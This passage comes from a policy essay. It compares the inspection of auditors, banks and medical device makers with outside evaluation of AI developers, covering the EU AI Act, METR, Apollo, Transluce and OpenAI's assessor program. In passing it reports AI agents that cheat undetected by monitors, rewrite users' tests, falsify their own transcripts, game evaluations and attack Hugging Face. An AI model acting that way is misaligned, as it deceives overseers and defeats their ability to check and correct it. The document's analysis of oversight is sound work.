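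The published version, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019), concentrates on auditors that received a report with no deficiencies. Their clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. The effects would probably be smaller in the United States, where Shroff's draft notes that regulation is stronger and companies already borrow more. Some evidence from the US stock market suggests that oversight makes accounts more believable. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) reports that investors responded more strongly to earnings news after PCAOB oversight began.

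Closer inspection also had a drawback. Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow (2024) found that after foreign governments let the inspectors in, companies did more "real" earnings management. This means changing the business itself to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research spending just before year-end. It can do more damage than making the accounts look better, because the company loses the research. Some AI models trained against a monitor likewise learned to cheat in ways the monitor didn't detect.

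### How China came to open its files

For more than a decade, China blocked the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from inspecting Chinese accounting firms while Chinese companies raised money on American exchanges. The PCAOB could have punished the firms, but they were obeying their own government. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which put pressure on the firms' clients instead. If the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that a foreign authority was obstructing inspections, the SEC would ban trading in the shares of companies that had used the affected auditors throughout.

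In 2021, the PCAOB found for the first time that it could not fully inspect audit firms in China. Roughly 200 China-based companies could have lost their US listings, according to Rappler (2023). In August 2022, China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement to let the inspectors in.

PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) gives three conditions that the board set for calling its access complete:

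- The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete work papers with nothing removed, and can keep the information they need.
- The board can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The board then tested whether China would keep to the agreement. It chose the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies, and didn't name its choices until after the signing. More than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. They began with five audits at two firms and added three more, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. They also asked for documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end, to see whether the authorities would meet both deadlines. In December 2022 the board withdrew its finding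 of obstruction. Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two that year, which made a future refusal riskier.

In 2023 the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and in three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong. Only eight audits were examined, and they were chosen partly for their sensitivity, so they can't show how common bad audits were in China. The board had also found similar problems during first inspections in other countries. But investors had relied on these firms' opinions for years and couldn't have known that the evidence behind some of them was inadequate.

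The dispute continued in February 2026, when SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would examine how robust the access was. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, went to Shanghai in October to observe inspections, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

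### The leaked inspection plans

KPMG's American firm had done poorly in past inspections, and from 2015 to 2017 senior people in its quality-control group obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2016 KPMG staff used that year's list to revise work papers for audits the firm had already signed. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes the scheme, and KPMG admitted the facts. A related SEC order found that the revisions substantially improved the firm's 2016 inspection results. In 2017 the group obtained the list again, but others at KPMG found out and told the firm's leaders before anyone could change the papers.

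A small example shows why the list was valuable. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year, 200 of them seriously deficient, and inspectors pick 50 at random. They should find about 10 deficient audits, a rate of 20%. If the firm has the list of those 50 and repairs 8 of the 10 in advance, the inspectors find 2 and report a rate of 4%. The true rate has fallen only from 20% to 19.2%, so the inspectors' answer would be wrong even if they had unrestricted access to every document.

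The PCAOB later issued a revised 2016 report on KPMG that found deficiencies in 22 of 51 audits. The SEC also found that KPMG staff had cheated on training exams the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures. Some passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

The leak came through people who moved between the regulator and the firm. Prosecutors said that a PCAOB inspections leader passed information to KPMG before joining it in 2015, then received later plans from a former colleague still at the board. The SEC charged six accountants (*Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018), and criminal convictions followed. In 2022, however, a federal appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information isn't "property" under the wire fraud law. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains that the government then conceded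 that its evidence was insufficient and asked the court to send back two pending appeals so that it could drop the cases. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that by March 2024 judges had also thrown out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty. One of them had already served eight months in prison.

Prosecutors in the KPMG case had to rely on a fraud statute that turned out not to cover leaking or using inspection plans. A law on AI inspections should therefore make either act an offense in its own right.

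### Better results that outsiders can't explain

The PCAOB publishes a report on every firm it inspects, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and then publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. This gives firms a reason to fix them quickly. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits*, found evidence consistent with inspections prompting auditors to correct their work on clients' financial controls. They also explain that inspections might not have had this effect, because inspectors don't choose audits at random, so the faults they find may not be typical, and because stricter auditors risk losing clients.

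In August 2026 the board published unusually good inspection results for the "Big Four" firms, which audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. The table gives the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies.

| Year of inspection | All Big Four firms | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports the board's view that audits kept improving. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is skeptical. The deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, but he calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the earlier trend pointed to 14% to 17%. He puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000, and suspects that the regulator became more lenient.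 The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and firms can privately challenge a draft finding before the public sees it.

Kramer admits that this is speculation. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors changed which audits they picked. The draft reports and the firms' objections to them could settle the matter, but the Act keeps both confidential. Kramer suggests that Congress or the firms' clients ask for them. He also wants confirmation that officials who used to work at Ernst & Young, including the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant, stayed out of any challenge by that firm.

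An AI regulator would face the same problem if it published only a count of failures. A fall in recorded gaming could mean safer models or weaker inspections, and outsiders could tell which only if they knew how inspectors chose samples and which findings they dropped.

In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis argues that the PCAOB learns too little about a firm by inspecting a handful of its audits, which aren't a statistical sample. He wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality-control system and use individual audits to check whether it works in practice, choosing audits that firms can't predict. This could reveal causes of problems that a sample of audits would miss. But inspectors could spend their time on well-written procedures that nobody follows, so they would still need to check individual audits.

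### Bank examiners

Bank examiners have broader access than audit inspectors. Federal law lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Federal supervisors must examine a bank on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and in good condition. The largest banks have year-round teams of examiners, who can read loan files, internal risk reports and board minutes.

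This access comes with strict secrecy. A bank may not publish the rating its examiners give it, and it can show them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. The secrecy encourages banks to be open with examiners and makes a critical report less likely to panic depositors. It also means the public can't see when examiners find a problem and do nothing.

Close supervision seems to help. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

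How supervisors use their access also matters a great deal. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting. Federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Both groups could see the same books, so a difference in access can't explain the gap.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what had caused the New York Fed's own failures. Beim's confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, that the search for consensus weakened their conclusions, and that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Regulators can come to share the outlook of the industry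 they regulate, which is known as "capture", and one person told Beim they had seen this set in within three weeks on the job.

The review relied on interviews, so it is better evidence about the culture than about how much that culture contributed to the crisis. But it identifies a risk for evaluators who work inside an AI company for long periods. Although they may learn more than a visitor would, they may also start to trust the company's explanations too much.

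Silicon Valley Bank is a better-documented case of supervisors who had the information and didn't act on it. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and it collapsed in March 2023 as depositors rushed to withdraw. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published in April 2023, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. It had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since at least 2017. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed that risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for that risk when it failed.

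The review concluded that supervisors failed to appreciate how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it grew, and failed to make it act quickly enough to fix those they did identify. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing a conclusion. More access to records would have done little to solve either failure. Similarly, OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue.

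A deadline might have helped more. A rule could require supervisors to penalize any bank or AI developer that fails to resolve a serious finding within a fixed period, or to explain in writing why they didn't impose a penalty.

### Internal audits at medical device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects medical device companies' factories and records. Its rules also require each company to audit itself, but for decades they exempted the audit reports from routine inspections. An FDA inspector could ask a senior manager to certify in writing that the company had done its internal audits and made any necessary corrections, but couldn't ask to read the reports. The exemption also covered supplier audits and management's reviews of the quality system.

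The FDA normally did not read companies' internal audit reports, in order to protect candor. An employee who expects an inspector to read an audit has a reason to leave out embarrassing problems, and the company is then less likely to fix them. The FDA could still seek the reports in some investigations and in court, and inspectors could read records of corrections that resulted from an audit.

The FDA ended the exemption in a rule published in February 2024 that took effect on February 2, 2026. The rule replaced most of the old requirements with an international standard, ISO 13485, which contains no such exemption. Companies that commented on the proposal warned that internal audits would become less frank. The FDA answered that keeping the exemption would undermine its effort to bring American rules into line with other countries', and that many companies were already showing these reports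 to foreign regulators and outside auditors.

The FDA's answer is fairly persuasive because it suggests that companies can write useful audits even when they know outsiders will read them. The comparison isn't exact, though, because an outside auditor can refuse to certify a company, while the FDA can also seize its products or take it to court. Employees may therefore be more careful about what they write for an FDA inspector. The rule has been in force for only ten months, too short a time to show whether reports have become less candid or inspectors have found more problems.

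AI developers produce similar material when their staff investigate reward hacking, and Anthropic has published some of its findings. Opening every internal investigation to regulators might discourage staff from recording what they suspect, but exempting them all would hide some of the best evidence of where gaming came from. The PCAOB's treatment of quality-control criticisms suggests a compromise. Inspectors could read internal investigations but keep them private for a year, and publish their criticisms only if the developer hadn't fixed the problem by then.

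### What AI oversight could adopt

A right to see records is useful only if the records still exist. Auditors must keep work papers for seven years, and AI developers could be similarly required to keep reward code, training attempts with their scores, and logs of agents' actions. Full training logs can be enormous, so a developer might keep a random sample of ordinary runs and everything connected with a serious incident. The logs would also need protection against later changes, since KPMG's staff revised work papers after the fact and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

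**Choice of samples.** The PCAOB refused to call its access in China complete until it could choose audits without consulting anyone. The investigators at OpenAI learned how much was missing from the company's selection only after they drew messages at random. An AI inspector should choose which training runs to examine and tell the developer as late as practical. The inspector should choose some runs at random, to estimate how common gaming is, and others based on signs of risk. The inspector should also keep the list from anyone who might soon work for the developer, as the KPMG case shows.

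An American accounting firm can't stop the PCAOB from asking how it pays its partners, whereas OpenAI could rule out questions about how it had trained its agents. An equivalent power over AI developers would include the right to question staff and to check a developer's summary against the original data. Inspectors would need technical skill to use it, because a training run has no standard set of work papers explaining what the developer did and why.

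China opened its audit files to American inspectors after more than a decade of failed negotiation, when its companies risked losing access to American investors. The threat worked because the United States controlled something the companies wanted. A government could likewise require access to an AI developer's records before the developer can sell its model to public agencies, or sell it in the country at all. A small country would have less leverage, since a developer might prefer to leave its market. Even a large country has to be willing to carry out the threat, which becomes harder once many businesses depend on the model.

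All of these powers concern records, and none of the three regimes tests whether inspectors could learn anything from a model's internals.

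## Who can now look inside AI developers, and on what terms

Federal law requires American accounting firms to open their files to inspectors. Most outsiders who look inside AI developers rely instead on contracts that the developer can decline to renew. The main exception is the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents from developers and access to their models, and to fine those that refuse.

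| Who | What they can usually see | Basis | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Anything up to full white-box and records access, depending on the job | Employment contract | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Selected records, some staff, raw chain of thought and sometimes internals | Contract | The developer |
| Contracted testers | Black-box or grey-box access to particular models, with a few internal documents | Contract with a confidentiality clause | The developer |
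| European Commission | Documents on request, then the model itself | EU AI Act | Nobody, short of a court or new legislation |
| British and American testing institutes | Black-box or grey-box access, usually before release | Voluntary agreements | The developer or the government |
| Independent researchers | Black-box access to commercial models, white-box access to open-weight ones | Terms of service or an open license | The developer, though it can't recall published weights |
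| The public | Outputs, and whatever the developer publishes | Terms of service, plus state laws that require some reports | The developer, apart from the required reports |

The people who see the most are also the easiest for a developer to remove. Independent researchers can read every activation of an open-weight model without asking permission, which is why so many of the controlled experiments used such models. But developers usually release these models without the reward code or training attempts, so researchers still can't trace where a model's gaming came from.

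### What the law requires

The EU AI Act gives the Commission two powers over companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Article 91 lets it request the technical documentation that the Act requires these companies to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model directly if the documents don't establish whether the company complies, or if the office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code.

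If the Commission suspected that a coding agent often rewrote its users' tests, it could request the developer's internal findings on test tampering, then give the model impossible tasks of its own. It is less clear whether the Commission could also read the agent's activations. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, activations or gradients, so a developer might argue that an ordinary interface is enough. The Act leaves the details of these evaluations to implementing rules.

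A company that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. But the Act doesn't require regular inspections like those American audit firms undergo, so the Commission needs a reason to investigate.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Commission's code of practice, which is voluntary and which Meta declined to sign in 2025. One of its appendices lists what a developer's in-house evaluation team may need, including activations, gradients, chain of thought, and logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. The wording for outside evaluators is looser. Their access must be "appropriate", which can mean current best practice, the state of the art, or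 something more innovative.

Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to three levels of access:

- "Best practice" means black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update to an existing model.
- "The state of the art" means grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with significantly greater capabilities.
- "More innovative" processes mean white-box access and comprehensive information, for a much larger jump or a release that depends on the results.

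The Commission may not share their reading. If they are right, a developer could sometimes satisfy the code while showing outsiders no internals and very few records. Outsiders may also have little time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

American states mostly require developers to report on themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law gives officials a general right to test a model or search its training records.

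Illinois has gone further. From January 2028, its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers will still choose their own auditors, as listed companies do, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects listed companies' auditors.

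The federal framework of June 2026, which covers government access to new models before release, is formally voluntary. Britain's institute also depends on companies' cooperation, and its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows the drawback. After problems were found in the model's safeguards against hacking, OpenAI said it had fixed them and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The institute had the expertise to check OpenAI's claim, but it had no power to require a check before the release.

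### Testers on contract

Most outside testers' contracts are confidential, but OpenAI published extracts from its own in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some of OpenAI's testers run their own evaluations, some review the company's methods, and some are subject experts who try realistic tasks and fill in surveys. By default they get models that are ready for release. Where OpenAI thinks the work requires it, they may also get raw chain of thought, unpublished results or a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result.

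Under the contracts, the output of an unreleased model, whatever the tester produces by using it, and the contract terms themselves are all confidential. A tester who found the coding agent rewriting tests before its release would need OpenAI's written approval to publish that. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but it could easily use the accuracy review to dispute the findings.

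Outside review of a developer's methods can be useful even when the reviewers run no tests themselves. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI shared its methods and the resulting transcripts with reviewers over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

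METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI provided the finished model, a version with fewer restrictions, the raw chain of thought, and written answers to questions about its safety practices. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, so the main result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. That result was the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

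METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect this, it would probably notice something worse. A later model that cheated less would be harder to judge, because training might have made it more honest or just better at avoiding detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. This seems the strongest argument for placing evaluators inside companies, and it applies directly to specification gaming.

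OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would use its review only to protect secrets, and METR made no changes it considered problematic. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Contracts can also cover models that are not about to go on sale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the raw chains of thought. Such models can cause harm without reaching customers, as an internal OpenAI model did a few months later at Hugging Face.

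### The September pledges and METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies joined. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access too.

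Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker, since OpenAI's ordinary testing contracts could arguably satisfy it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The members have company hardware and office space, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). That comparison is more informative than "employee-like", because employees such as recruiters and interpretability researchers differ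 greatly in what they can access.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

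The first results became public three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had no veto over METR's main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had no way to check those conclusions.

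METR used its freedom to disagree. After seeing the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which would have been much harder to argue from the public report alone.

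### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessment in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On November 16, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from that announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, and from the assessors.

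| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring records and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internals | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software |
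| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved versions, training attempts, test runs and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |

METR's assignment addresses the biggest gap in the Hugging Face investigation, whose terms excluded the agents' training. If the training run rewarded attempts that tampered with tests, METR may be able to find those attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed resources. But OpenAI chose the run, so METR can't establish whether other runs rewarded tampering.

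Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated job is to analyze internals, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings. It will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. For now, the white-box part of the program mainly helps OpenAI debug its training, while the assessors with a clearer public role rely mostly on records and text.

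Apollo Research has the longest published schedule. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims:

1. Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
2. Demanding tests don't bring out such behavior.
3. Models haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

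Apollo will publish two reports. Each will list the questions it couldn't assess.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out unusually specific terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December 2026, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes go to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly.

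Transluce is not allowed to publish any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model, and the committee will receive the full findings. Under the same rule, an assessor who had tested the main model behind the Hugging Face attack before it happened could not have warned the public about the model. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details have not yet been agreed.

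Critics made the same comparison with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages, like Volkswagen's internal records, could show when the company learned of a problem. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

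OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly meets the White House Accord but clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit such credible assessors. Both judgments seem right, because the program gives outsiders far more access than they had in 2025, but most people wouldn't call one organization's six-week visit and another's sample of a single training run "employee-like".

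### Should outsiders see what insiders see?

Apollo Research and AVERI want outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own evaluators. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI as an auditing organization in January 2026. Apollo proposes what it calls training-run assessments, in which an outside team would examine saved versions of a model, its training attempts, the tasks and rewards, the fine-tuning data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend.

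The studies of training data and reward records support much the same conclusion for ordinary gaming. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it plans to sell or otherwise supply such assessments.

Equal access would also stop developers from choosing what their assessors can see. OpenAI now decides which of Transluce's requests to grant, and a request for activations or old training logs may be hardest to justify before anyone has seen what they contain. But equal access helps only with what insiders themselves examine. If a developer's own safety team never checks activations for signs of gaming, equal access wouldn't require anyone to build the tools for doing so.

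AVERI also wants auditors to state how much confidence their audits can support. Its framework, which Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors, defines four "AI Assurance Levels", and stronger assurance requires deeper access to non-public information. A buyer could then distinguish an audit that relied on prompts from one that included training records, even if neither found gaming. The AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to describe its terms.

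Developers' objections are mainly about secrecy and time. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can let an evaluator work out details of a model's architecture, and that someone who learns how safety filters fail could help attackers. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This concern is practical because METR has, or will soon have, people examining both Anthropic and OpenAI. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who know the systems, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems with safeguards that other industries already use.

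In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who helped lead the Hugging Face investigation, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can compare a company's accounts with agreed rules, but AI developers seldom make standardized safety claims that an auditor could prove false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. She would rather companies publish the evidence, so that other researchers can debate it, than have everyone rely on the private judgment of a few evaluators.

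That criticism is weaker for specification gaming, because some of the facts can be checked. One evaluator can count how many rewarded training attempts edited a test file, and another can repeat the count. The criticism applies fully to the claim that a model's reasoning would reveal any attempt at subversion. Apollo has only four months to assess that claim and three others.

### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

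Shortly after Amodei's announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

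Anthropic's stated requirements for evaluators are financial: they shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it for money. Friendships are harder to restrict by contract, and people who understand how leading models work tend to know each other. Excluding everyone with a connection to the company would rule out much of the available expertise. Disclosure and a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company seem more realistic, and OpenAI's protocols include headings for both.

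METR's conduct is some evidence against the charge that it can't be critical. It publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, and it told readers how much of the evidence Anthropic had removed. Gyges wrote before either report appeared, but his point about authority doesn't depend on METR's character. Bank supervisors can demand a document and penalize a bank that withholds it, while METR can only ask, complain publicly or leave. Anthropic could also end the arrangement right after an unwelcome report.

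The threat of public embarrassment gives evaluators some leverage, particularly now that both companies have made promises that journalists can quote. It works best when a refusal is visible. If an evaluator quietly avoids an awkward question to keep its access, outsiders have nothing to notice, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted that worries about future cooperation had influenced some of their drafting. A legal right of access would remove that worry because the developer could no longer withdraw access.

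### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to explain what the evaluators are looking at. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

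Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They write that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Balesni had been talking with outsiders about limits on models whose reasoning people can't monitor, and understood that senior staff supported this. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident, and says she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

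Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published its findings, and the letter naturally presents its writers' conduct in the best light. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since an employee can act in good faith and still break a rule, especially one the company is still writing. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, takes the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). The dismissals can't prove that without the facts of the case, but they do show that a developer can remove an evaluator's main contact without consulting the evaluator.

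The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see. METR was still among the four assessors OpenAI named in November, but the approved list of employees and the rule on confirming their statements look more like the narrowing the letter warned about. They also answer the letter's request for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organizations. Employees on the list now know they may talk to assessors, but anyone else has a good reason to keep quiet.

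The law gives such a colleague only limited protection. SB 53 covers safety staff at large developers who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who tell METR or Apollo. A researcher who had noticed the coding agent earning rewards for rewritten tests could safely report it to California's attorney general only if it amounted to a catastrophic risk, which it probably wouldn't. The researcher would need OpenAI's permission to tell an assessor working alongside them.

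## How secrets are protected while auditors work

Limiting whom assessors can talk to protects a developer's secrets, but it also limits the evidence they can gather. Other safeguards restrict that evidence less, and some would let an auditor test a model's internals without holding its weights.

### What each side wants to hide

The weights are the most valuable secret. They cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) also identifies architecture and training methods as secrets, which competitors could copy. Training data may contain personal information or expose the developer to copyright claims, and details of the safeguards could help attackers get around them. An audit can also create new secrets,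 such as a transcript in which a model with its safeguards off explains how to work with a dangerous pathogen, which is hazardous whoever holds it.

Auditors mostly need to hide their tests. Suppose an auditor of the coding agent writes 200 impossible tasks and the developer records them as they arrive. The developer could train its next model to behave well on those tasks without fixing its habit of rewriting tests elsewhere. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, withheld their fully hidden questions from OpenAI's o3 and used a "semi-private" set instead. Bucknall and colleagues point out that cheating would be easier for a developer than it was for Volkswagen on emissions tests, because the developer usually knows when a test is happening and runs the model itself.

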